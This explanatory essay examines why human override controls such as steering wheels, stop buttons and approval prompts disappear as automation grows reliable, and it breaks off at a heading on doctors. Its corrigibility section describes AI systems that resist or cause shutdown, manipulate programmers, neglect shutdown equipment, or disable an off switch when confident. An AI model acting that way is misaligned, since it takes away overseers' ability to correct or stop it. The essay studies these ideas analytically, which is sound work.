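# Why human override controls disappear as automation becomes reliable, and what keeps them

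## What is a human override, and what does it cost to keep?

A human override is any means by which a person can stop, correct or replace what an automated system is doing. Examples include the emergency stop on a factory line, the steering wheel in a self-driving car, the hand-turned valve beside an automatic one, and the prompt that asks a person to agree before a program deletes a file. Engineers provide overrides in case automation goes wrong. Failures become rarer as the automation improves, but the cost of keeping the override does not fall, so firms in several industries have removed the controls.

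Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat driverless taxi, has been built both with and without a steering wheel and pedals. The cars that began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 have neither, while some test cars have both. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), written for firefighters and tow crews, lists what comes with the wheel: an accelerator and a brake pedal, extra low-voltage cabling, supports for the steering column, and a front airbag that moves into the wheel. In a test car, a person in the left seat who sees trouble ahead can steer around it, whereas in the taxi that person can ask the car to pull over. Condon (2026) reported in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* that Tesla's taxi service had used only conventional Teslas until the launch, so every car in the fleet had a wheel.

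### Stopping, taking over, approving

Overrides come in three kinds. A stop control halts the system, a takeover control lets a person do the task instead, and an approval prompt holds an action until a person agrees to it. They are poor substitutes for one another because each guards against a different failure.

Without a stop control, a bad action continues until it finishes or hits something. Tesla's Cybercab has a limited stop control, which lets passengers trigger a stop but leaves the braking to the car. According to the *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), a Stop button between the dome lights sends an immediate request to pull over, ends the ride and connects the passenger to support staff. The car then looks for a place at the side of the road, which may take longer on a highway. If the car does not stop, or the danger is imminent, the passenger can pull the door lever all the way up.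 This releases the door mechanically and makes the car stop in its lane, although at high speed it may only start another pull-over.

The British broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson has described riding in a car with a weak stop control. Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* relates his account of a trip in Texas in which the car ran red lights, braked for obstacles that were not there and kept driving after it reached the destination. Clarkson says he could not stop it. This is one passenger's story from a newspaper column, so it does not show how often such failures happen.

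A stop control is also enough only if the machine is safe once it stands still. That is true of a conveyor belt but not of an airliner in flight, and for a car it depends on where the car has stopped. If a Cybercab stops in the middle of an intersection, Tesla would mostly prefer to move it remotely, as the technology site Gizmodo noted from the company's instructions, but responders may have to push it out of the way. To be pushed, the car must have low-voltage power, and the responder must be in uniform and ready to show identification to a camera on the door pillar. The parking brake comes on if the car rolls faster than 5 miles per hour or the power runs low, and once the airbags have deployed, the car can be pushed only if it can still shift into neutral. When the automation stops and there is no takeover control, the task stays undone, the machine is in the way, and a fire crew who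 had no part in choosing its controls may have to deal with it.

The loss of an approval prompt is harder to notice. The system carries on as before, only faster, until it does something a person would have refused, and the person finds out afterwards. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can undo the action. A bad draft letter takes a few minutes to fix, while a payment to the wrong account or a deleted database may be impossible to recover.

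### Space, money, latency and throughput

All of these controls cost something to keep, even when nobody touches them.

The most visible drawback of keeping a steering wheel and pedals is the space they take up. Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, has approval to offer paid rides in a boxy car with four inward-facing seats and no obvious place for a driver (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). The trade publication WardsAuto judged that a wheel and pedals would significantly reduce the room inside a Cybercab. They also make the test cars less useful as passenger vehicles, since nobody can secure a child seat on the driver's side with the wheel there.

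The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, estimated the cost of manual steering controls in March 2022, when it adapted its crash-protection standards to cars without a driver's seat. NHTSA (2022) calculated what a manufacturer would save on each car by leaving out the controls, then subtracted the cost of giving the left front seat the same protection as the passenger seat beside it. The net saving averaged $995 per vehicle in 2018 dollars, with a plausible range of $636 to $1,350. This is a projection for 2050, and the agency assumed that 5.8 million new vehicles that year, 31 percent of sales, would be of a kind that only software can drive. The total saving for the year would be nearly $5.8 billion. Discounted to 2022 at 3 percent, it is about $2.5 billion, or $435 a car.

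A thousand dollars is a small part of the price of a car, and it covers only the hardware. Controls also need certification. Two federal standards, on protecting the driver from the steering column in a crash and on how far the column may move backwards, no longer apply to vehicles without a steering control, so removing the wheel avoids those tests. Removal can also create paperwork. NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab's certification the day after the launch. A steering wheel is useful only if somebody in the car can drive, and a taxi driver's hourly wages soon add up to more than the price of the wheel. Training costs money even when there is no driver. By December 2025, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had taught more than 25,000 first responders how to deal with its cars.

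Latency is the delay that a check or a human decision adds before an action takes effect. If a broker tests each order against the customer's credit limit before sending it to an exchange, the order arrives later by the length of the test. This does not matter to someone buying shares to keep for ten years, but a trading firm that makes its money by arriving first can lose a trade because of a very small delay, which gives competitors who skip the test an advantage.

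Throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, falls when work has to wait for a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a Saturday in December 2025 when a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request for confirmation before going ahead. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the slow responses added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo eventually paused the service and sent its cars back to their depots in waves.

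A queue like this can form suddenly once requests arrive faster than workers can confirm them. Suppose one worker needs 30 seconds for each confirmation, and so clears 120 an hour. At 100 requests an hour, most cars wait very little. At 180 an hour, 60 requests are left over after the first hour, and a car that joins the line then waits half an hour, even though each check still takes 30 seconds. A prompt can therefore add little delay for months, then cause long delays on the one afternoon when every machine meets the same difficulty, which is also when human judgement might be worth having.

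Waymo said it had set up the confirmations out of caution in its early days and was now "refining them to match our current scale". It announced software that gives the cars information about regional outages so that they act more decisively, better emergency planning, and more training for first responders, but no additional staff to answer the requests. It is hard to call this plan reckless, because the cars had handled most of the dead signals without trouble and the override itself had helped block the streets that day.

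Overrides can do harm in other ways too, and these risks should be weighed along with the four costs. Tesla warns passengers that ending a trip improperly can cause an accident, and WardsAuto suggests that a wheel in a driverless taxi might create confusion about when the person behind it should intervene.

### How a control goes missing

The most obvious way to lose a control is to remove it. The Next Web (2026) reported that Tesla had tested Cybercab prototypes with a steering wheel and pedals in several US cities before it put the production version, which has neither, on the roads in Austin. This kind of removal is at least visible, so passengers notice it when they open the door and regulators can ask about it.

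A control can also stay in place but lose its authority or its function. The Cybercab has an on-screen joystick for moving the car in an emergency. Two people who found it on the touchscreen could not make the car move, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*; first responders have to call Tesla's support line and show a badge before they can use it. The lock is reasonable, because without it any passenger could drive the taxi from the screen, but it means that someone on the support line decides whether the control works. The joystick also needs electricity, and Tesla warns that the touchscreen may not work after a collision and recommends against reconnecting low-voltage power then, because of the risk of fire.

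The same car has an override that responders can use without anyone's permission. They cut a loop of cable in two places to isolate the high-voltage battery. But the loop takes work to reach. The main one is under a hood that Tesla's staff open remotely. If the car has lost power, a crew can release the hood with a 48-volt supply, but not a 12-volt one. A second loop is behind interior trim on one side and two steel panels on the other.

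The least visible loss happens when the control stays in good order but nobody on hand can use it. A plant might have a manual valve for every automatic one. An inspector checks that the valves turn and signs the form, which does not record whether the plant still has a night shift or whether anyone on it knows which valve to close first. People also lose the ability to do a task by hand after long reliance on automation, so even an experienced crew may be less able to take over than their job titles suggest. The override can then pass inspection without working, even if no one ever decided to remove it. A training course lapses, a retiring operator is not replaced, and the accounts list the saving under wages.

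*Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an NBC interview in which Austin's fire chief, Matthew McElearney, said that the car's touchscreen controls need power, limit the speed and take some training "or maybe some finesse" to operate. A firefighter may also have to use the screen while wearing gloves or covered in dust and sweat. Anyone who can drive already knows how to use a steering wheel, but each fire department has to teach its crews to use the joystick, and keep teaching them, for a situation that most will seldom face.

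### Corrigibility

So far the machine has had no stake in whether anybody stops it, but AI safety researchers worry about machines that might. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They set at least four requirements for such a system. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the problem. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, so any new systems it builds must be corrigible too.

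A system that pursues almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying switched on. One possible fix is to give the system points for its task if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed reward for switching itself off if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that too small a reward gives the system an incentive to prevent a press, and too large a reward gives it an incentive to cause one. Say the task is worth 10 points and the chance of a press is one half. With a reward of 0, the system expects 5 points if it leaves the button alone, but 8.1 if it can cut the chance of a press to a tenth by giving up 1 of the task's points. With a reward of 30, it expects 20 points if it leaves the button alone, but 27.9 if it gives up the point to raise the chance of a press to nine tenths, perhaps by frightening its programmers. When interference takes 1 point, the system gains nothing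 from it if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. That range narrows as interference takes fewer points, and only a reward of 10, equal to the value of the task, removes the incentive however few that is.

Researchers call this balancing method utility indifference. A system built this way won't resist shutdown, but it may let the shutdown mechanism deteriorate. *Human Control* (2023) points out in its literature review that such a system may have no incentive to preserve equipment used only during shutdown. The review also found that no algorithm up to then had met all the criteria set by Soares and colleagues.

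People can correct a machine only if it accepts the correction and they still have a working way to give it. Work on corrigibility is mostly about the first condition and tends to assume the second. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), for instance, a corrigible system is one that will not obstruct its operators when shutdown procedures are "already designed and ready to execute". Either condition can fail while the other holds. A Cybercab may respond to every request to pull over, but if its battery dies in an intersection, people have no controls for steering it out of the way. A system with a working off switch may have reasons to keep people from using it.

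A machine that accepts being shut down still needs an off switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) says the purpose of a shutdown button is to turn the system off when all other assurances have failed, and the machine's willingness to cooperate is one of those assurances. Soares and colleagues proposed that the machine should maintain its own off switch, but they proposed no similar requirement for the company that sells it. In aviation, road transport, finance and heavy industry, companies decided with their customers and regulators whether there would be a switch at all.

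## Why does an override look less worthwhile as automation improves?

A firm that is deciding whether to keep an override can compare what the control saves with what it costs. A simple model, which is only an illustration and comes from no published study, shows how the comparison changes as the machine gets better. The firm keeps the override when

s × F × q × L > C + W

F is the number of failures per year that need a person to step in, q is the chance that the person succeeds, and L is the loss that a success avoids. The firm bears a share s of that loss, and the rest, the external loss, falls on passengers, neighbours or customers. C is the yearly cost of the control and of keeping people able to use it. W is the expected yearly harm from people stepping in when they should have left the machine alone.

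Suppose a machine fails ten times a year. A practised operator prevents the loss eight times in ten, each rescue saves $1 million, and the firm bears the whole of any loss. The override is worth $8 million a year. If it costs $0.5 million and W is zero, nobody will suggest removing it. Now suppose the machine fails only once in ten years. The operators are out of practice, so q drops to 0.3, and the firm's contracts leave it with only half of any loss. The override is now worth $15,000 a year and still costs $0.5 million. Most of the change comes from the hundredfold drop in failures. The other two changes together divide the value by about five.

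On those figures, the firm is right to remove the control. A regulator who counted everybody's losses would agree, because the override saves only $30,000 a year in total. But if the rare failure costs $100 million, the override is worth $1.5 million a year to the firm, three times its cost. A firm can easily miss this if it multiplies its new failure rate by its old average loss. Engineers tend to fix the common faults first, so the remaining failures may be different and more expensive.

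The share s can also fall as the loss grows. A company with $20 million in assets cannot pay for a $100 million accident, so an override that saves $3 million a year in total is worth at most $600,000 a year to the company. Liability law also affects s. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models how the law should divide the cost of damage to outsiders between the manufacturer of a predictive system, who decides how accurate to make it, and the person who uses its predictions. Whoever decides on the controls has little reason to pay for them if they are liable for little of the damage.

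### The price of attention

A valve costs the same whether or not anyone turns it, but when an override depends on a person checking the machine's work, the cost C can rise as the machine improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose an employer pays a checker a bonus for every correct item, and reading an item properly takes effort that the checker values at $1. If the machine gets one item in ten wrong, careful reading earns the bonus one extra time in ten, so a $10 bonus is enough. If the machine gets one item in a thousand wrong, the bonus has to be $1,000, and the employer owes it on almost every item, including those the machine had already got right. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that with simple bonuses like this, the required pay grows at least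 in proportion to 1/p, where p is the machine's error rate. More elaborate schemes may slow the growth, but if pay depends only on accuracy, the required pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

They propose planting errors. If the employer puts a deliberate mistake into one item in twenty and pays $20 for each one the checker corrects, careful reading earns the checker an average of $1 an item, however reliable the machine is. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, or checkers will learn to recognise them and skip the rest.

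The proofs assume that checkers care only about pay and effort, and that the employer cannot see whether they are attentive. These assumptions are more realistic for office work than for flying, since a pilot has other reasons to stay alert. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists what a rational manager might do about the cost of oversight: delay the better system, choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or rely on the AI alone and accept an occasional failure. For AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out a problem beyond wages: effective oversight can undermine the reason for buying an agent, which is that it works without supervision.

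### When stepping in does harm

The best argument for removing an override is that the harm from mistaken interventions, W, can exceed the harm the override prevents. Suppose an operator meets 10,000 situations a year in which stepping in is possible, and wrongly steps in once. The machine fails once in ten years, and the operator rescues three failures in ten, so there are about 33 mistaken interventions for every rescue. If a mistake costs $50,000 and a rescue saves $1 million, the override does $50,000 of harm a year to prevent $30,000. The firm should then remove it even if the control is free and the firm bears every loss. Better training could change the answer. At one mistake in 100,000 situations, the harm falls to $5,000 a year, and a cheap override is worth having. But as the machine improves, the operator has to be more accurate for the override to prevent more harm than it causes.

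A well-known result about corrigible machines has the same structure, except that the machine decides whether its off switch keeps working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to do whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. It can turn itself off, which has a value of zero. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or turn the robot off.

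Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the human. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 5 if the human always chooses correctly, because only the good action goes ahead. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Soares and colleagues could at best make a machine indifferent to its off switch, but this robot has a positive reason to keep it.

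The robot has less reason to wait if the human makes mistakes. When the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 5 − 9e, and the robot does better by acting at once if e is above 44 percent. Mistakes weaken the reason to wait much faster if the robot is already fairly sure. If the chance of the bad outcome is 1 percent instead of 50, acting at once is worth 9.82 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 9.98e, so the robot should bypass anyone who errs more than about 0.8 percent of the time. The threshold is lower because the human's judgement can improve the outcome much less often, even though the human is no less accurate.

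Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Δ is what the robot gains by waiting for the human's decision. E[π′] measures how closely the human's permission follows the true value of the action, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting helps when the robot is unsure and the human is a good judge. It helps less when the human is likely to overrule a guess that was probably right. A robot that is certain will wait only for a human who never errs. In the paper's example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

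The formal model optimistically assumes that the human errs mostly when little is at stake, but real operators also make mistakes in emergencies. Later work has relaxed some of the model's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), uncertainty is necessary for a robot to leave the switch alone when the human is not fully rational.

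A developer cannot solve the problem by making the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and others in which a machine that acts on a person's underlying preferences can serve that person better than one that obeys instructions literally, if it understands those preferences well. It also repeats Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own caveat that a robot able to learn what the human wants in some other way may do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

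These arguments for bypassing a person hold only if the machine's confidence is justified. A robot that is 99 percent sure but wrong will make the same calculation as one that is right, and will disable the switch when somebody most needs it.

### What a clean record can show

A firm faces a similar difficulty in estimating F. If failures arrive at random at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of seeing none in five years is e to the power −0.5, or about 61 percent, so most firms with such a machine will not need the override in that time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, five years without a failure rule out only rates above 0.6 a year. The record is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.6, at which the override would be worth $9 million a year to a firm facing a $100 million loss, and with a rate close to zero, at which it would be worth almost nothing.

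Pooling records across firms helps only if their failures are independent. A thousand firms that each suffer 0.1 independent failures a year will have about 500 between them in five years, enough to estimate the rate well. If they all run the same software and it fails everywhere at once, they effectively have one record, and there is a 61 percent chance that none of them will have had a failure in that time. A simultaneous failure is also likely to be worse for each firm, because they will all need the same repair crews and support staff on the same day. Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut was a small example of this within one fleet.

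Errors can also cluster within one machine. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) cites experiments in which an early mistake makes later ones more likely, because a language model reuses its own false claim as a premise. Suppose a system errs on one step in a thousand. If the errors are independent, five in a row will happen once in a quadrillion attempts. If each error raises the chance of the next to one half, five in a row will happen about once in 16,000 attempts. The average error rate on single steps can't be used to tell these cases apart. One of the experiments did not find that early mistakes made later ones more likely in models that reason at length before they answer.

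An agent's success on ordinary tasks doesn't reliably predict the failures that overrides guard against. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks to see whether agents that complete more tasks are also more dependable. They ran tasks repeatedly, reworded the instructions, made tools fail, and compared each agent's stated confidence with its results. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose clearly, but overall reliability improved only a little. They deliberately left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent would still get a good average.

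The study covers natural variation and accidental faults but not deliberate misbehavior, which is one of the main worries behind corrigibility. Stronger models have also appeared since. A million tasks without an error suggest that the error rate is below about three in a million, provided that future tasks resemble past ones. But if none of those tasks gave the system a chance to gain something large by disobeying, the record contains no evidence about whether it would disobey when given that chance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes systems that are aligned in most contexts and misaligned in a few rare ones. It predicts that a practical amount of human oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case but may not prevent these rare failures.

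Records collected while the override was in place also cover only how the system behaves when somebody can stop it. A conveyor belt's motor fails just as often without an off switch, but a system that can take the switch into account might behave differently once the switch is removed, so F itself could rise.

Reliability still has some value as evidence. A machine that makes fewer errors of every observed kind probably makes fewer of some unobserved kinds too, and near misses can reveal a serious fault before it does damage. A firm that demanded proof against every imaginable failure would never remove any control, even one that does more harm than good. But the evidence is much better for small, frequent failures than for large, rare ones, and in the worked example only the large, rare failure justifies the override.

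### Drift

The model treats removal as a single decision by somebody who can see all the terms. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how an organisation can lose its protections without any such decision. Rasmussen pictured people at work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the firm goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. People also vary their methods from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random jostling of molecules in a gas, so somebody may eventually cross that boundary.

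Backup defences make this drift hard to see. Suppose a plant has ten faults a year and three independent checks, each of which stops 90 percent of the faults that reach it. An accident then happens once in a hundred years on average. If one department drops its check, the rate rises to once in ten years, but the plant will probably still run for five years without an accident, so no one notices a difference. If each check costs $200,000 a year and an accident costs $1 million, dropping one check saves $200,000 a year and adds $90,000 in expected losses, which seems worthwhile. But if two departments each drop a check, believing the other checks are still in place, they save $400,000 a year and add $990,000 in expected losses, because the plant can now expect an accident every year.

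Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment that increased the load, truck companies routinely sent overweight vehicles, and passenger numbers ran over the limit. The operators were pressing to save time and had moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where a different berth forced the crew to change its docking procedure. People in separate parts of the business made these choices to save money or effort in their own work, and none of them could see the combined effect. Rasmussen concluded that under these conditions, preventing the slip that triggered the accident would only have meant that another triggered it later.

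The same account draws on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, which were all disasters. An investigator who starts from a disaster will usually find earlier shortcuts. Companies that took similar shortcuts and never had an accident are not included, so the cases cannot show how often drift ends badly or how fast it happens. The mechanism is still plausible, because companies face pressure to cut costs and workload every day but rarely get a warning that they are near the limit of safe operation.

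How long a manager stays in the job matters too. At 0.1 failures a year, a manager who removes an override and moves on after three years has a 74 percent chance of leaving before a failure occurs. The saving from removing it appears in all three years' budgets. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of running an AI agent that helps explain why the saving is so easy to see. The formula adds a small cost for each decision the agent makes alone, a larger one for each decision it passes to a person, and a penalty for the agent's mistakes. If a case involves 20 decisions, at one cent each for the agent and $2 each for a person, cutting the referrals from five to one lowers the cost from $10.15 to $2.19. The firm saves that $7.96 on every case, but pays the penalty only when the agent gets something wrong, and perhaps only after somebody notices.

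*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that people will lose control of AI in much the same way, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" that each save time or money. Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would stop such drift, since people adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns can counter the drift, but only while they continue. He thought making the boundary visible was more promising, so that people know how close they are and can practise working there.

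### Competition

A firm may understand all of this and still be unable to afford the override. Suppose two firms sell the same service, and one of them drops a control that costs $0.5 million a year. It can cut its prices and win customers until its first serious failure. At 0.1 failures a year, there is about an even chance that this takes more than seven years, and the firm that kept the control may have closed by then. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues more generally that firms that would like to keep some discretion over decisions may have to give it up because their competitors have. Competition has also pushed trading firms to remove delays of far less than a second.

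Several recent economic models describe parts of the process. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of checking the result. Computing keeps lowering the cost of automation, but human time and experience limit how far the cost of checking can fall, so machines can cheaply do a growing amount of work that is too expensive to verify. Using the unverified output becomes rational for each firm because much of the risk falls on others, as in the simple model when s is small. Catalini and colleagues also warn against using one AI to check another, since the two may share blind spots. They expect the supply of human checkers to shrink as well, because junior employees no longer do the routine work that would have taught them to judge it.

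Overrides may also disappear suddenly. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms gradually reduce their share of human workers under some conditions, while under others a whole industry replaces its human-staffed firms once AI production becomes cheaper. The model is about employment, so it applies to overrides only indirectly, but a firm that loses its operators also loses their ability to intervene. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds that the pressure to automate is worst in fragmented industries, where each firm ignores the customers lost to layoffs across all firms. Safety could work similarly. A company with most of a market would suffer most of the public distrust after an accident, so it would have more reason to prevent one than any one of many small firms.

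These models are theoretical, and their conclusions depend on assumptions about costs that may not hold in a given industry. Evidence on what practitioners expect is limited, but almost all the people interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that having a human approve the machine's work is the current default, and many expected supervision to loosen. Defence surveillance was an exception, because national law requires a human to take responsibility for lethal decisions. A legal duty that applies to every competitor removes the advantage of being first to drop the control.

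*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from firms to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. Once AI can do the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to firms that hand their decisions to AI. People will also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, so their ability to intervene will decline even before the automation arrives. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits will need their citizens less, and companies can use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion. People could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system tries to seize power.

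Kulveit and colleagues recommend rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more value people lose by following a rule, the stronger their incentive to get around it, and a country that adopts the rule alone may fall behind others.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, doubts that everyone would lose power in this way unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning they failed to pursue what people wanted. It argues that people would still own capital and live on the income when wages disappeared. The few dozen leaders of the main states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and would have every reason to coordinate. It considers a concentration of power in these leaders' hands a more likely danger. It also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI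 as a loss, applying the argument from W to a whole civilisation: people are often selfish and incompetent, so if an aligned AI would decide better, it could be "a grave mistake" to refuse.

The reply is persuasive about owners, but less so about overrides. An AI manager that serves its owner perfectly will still judge whether a control is worthwhile by the owner's share of the loss. If a failure would cost the firm $1 million and its neighbours $99 million, the AI may recommend removing the control, just as a human manager would.

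Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the different objection that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios treat technology as the driving force and include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People have organised, protested and changed direction in the past, and social conflict over AI may begin well before the technology reaches the point that the scenarios describe. The criticism is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and answer that economic power can weaken political resistance. But they do not estimate how strong the resistance might be. *How to Count AIs* (2026) states the hopeful view that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

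Public resistance could bring back some controls, particularly after a highly visible accident, but it works less well against gradual or hidden losses. Whether it comes too late also depends on what has been lost. A manufacturer can put a steering wheel back into next year's model, but an industry that has stopped training operators may need years to replace them.

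## Can people still use an override they rarely need?

An override is worth more when the person using it is likely to succeed, and that likelihood can fall while the control sits unused. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, mainly with examples from process plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to do the rest, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Because something is usually already wrong at that point, the operator needs more skill than in normal operation, but has had no practice running the plant day to day. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. A firm that sets its training budget by how often operators step in will instead spend less on training as its automation becomes more reliable.

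The operator can fail because they don't notice the fault, have lost the skill to deal with it, or don't know what the system was doing when it happened.

When people rarely need an override, their attention is the first thing to fail. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Rare faults therefore need an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some managers make operators log the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct.

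Skill decays more slowly. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After years of watching instead of operating, the experienced operator may overshoot too, and can't easily tell whether the fault or their own handling is causing the swings. Operators also forget how the plant behaves if they don't use that knowledge.

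Even a well-practiced operator needs to know the current state of the plant. Operators of manually run plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to respond to an alarm within a minute has no time for that. Drivers have a similar problem. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier experiments, found that drivers of highly automated cars who did other things were less aware of the situation than people driving by hand. Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (2025) reports mixed evidence on partly automated cars, where the driver is still supposed to watch the road.

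### Better routine work, worse recoveries

Psychologists call one version of this problem the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. More automation improves routine work but makes people perform worse when the automation breaks down. The idea rests largely on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which several of its authors later defended in a reply to critics. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of automation from least to most automated and checked whether performance rose or fell with the ranking. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 that it always got worse.

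Across 16 experiments, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance on routine work was +0.51. In nine experiments, researchers also made the automation fail and had people do the task by hand, and there the average correlation was −0.34. More automation made people worse at taking over in five of those nine. The damage appeared greatest when the automation went from informing people to choosing the action for them. The correlation after a failure was then −0.90, but that figure seems to come from only two experiments. Because the method uses rankings, the correlations show the direction of the effect but little about its size.

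Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict what happens in complex workplaces, which they think are fundamentally different from simple ones. They tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant and found no trade-off, as they reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation and its measures were too weak to support that conclusion. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, also found little sign of a trade-off in a complex control task. People reported less workload as automation increased, even during disruptions. Their performance varied least at the highest level of automation, but this doesn't show how well they would cope without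 it.

Automation's benefit in routine work is fairly well established. It plausibly does harm when it breaks down, but the size of that harm among professionals is unknown. The students in these experiments had only just learned the task and had no old skill to lose, so the results are mostly about attention and awareness. Skill decay has to be studied in people who once did the job by hand.

### Pilots

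Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. Only two said that, to keep in practice, they at least sometimes switched off both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls.

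The pilots' hand-flying held up well anyway. While arriving at an airport with both aids off, they missed 15 percent of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 8 percent on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. In an interview with Inside Science, Casner compared hand-flying skills to tying shoes or riding a bike.

Navigation was much worse. When the pilots had to find their way without the flight computer, something none of them ever practised, only one of the 16 avoided a significant error. Seven misplaced the point at which a pilot has to give up a landing, and three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. Nearly all of them could still operate the old radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

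The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 set off the warning that the aircraft was close to a stall, and half did so at least four times. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust.

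About every two minutes during normal flying, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with the navigation computer and 5 percent without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and needed more stall warnings before they recovered. Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't. That may be right, but poor navigators could also be more easily distracted for some other reason, and 16 pilots are too few to settle it. The study also tested each pilot only once, so it cannot show how well they had navigated before. But they all reported considerable early training, and a 1971 experiment that tested pilots before and after four months without flying found the same split between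 hand skills and thinking skills.

### Doctors

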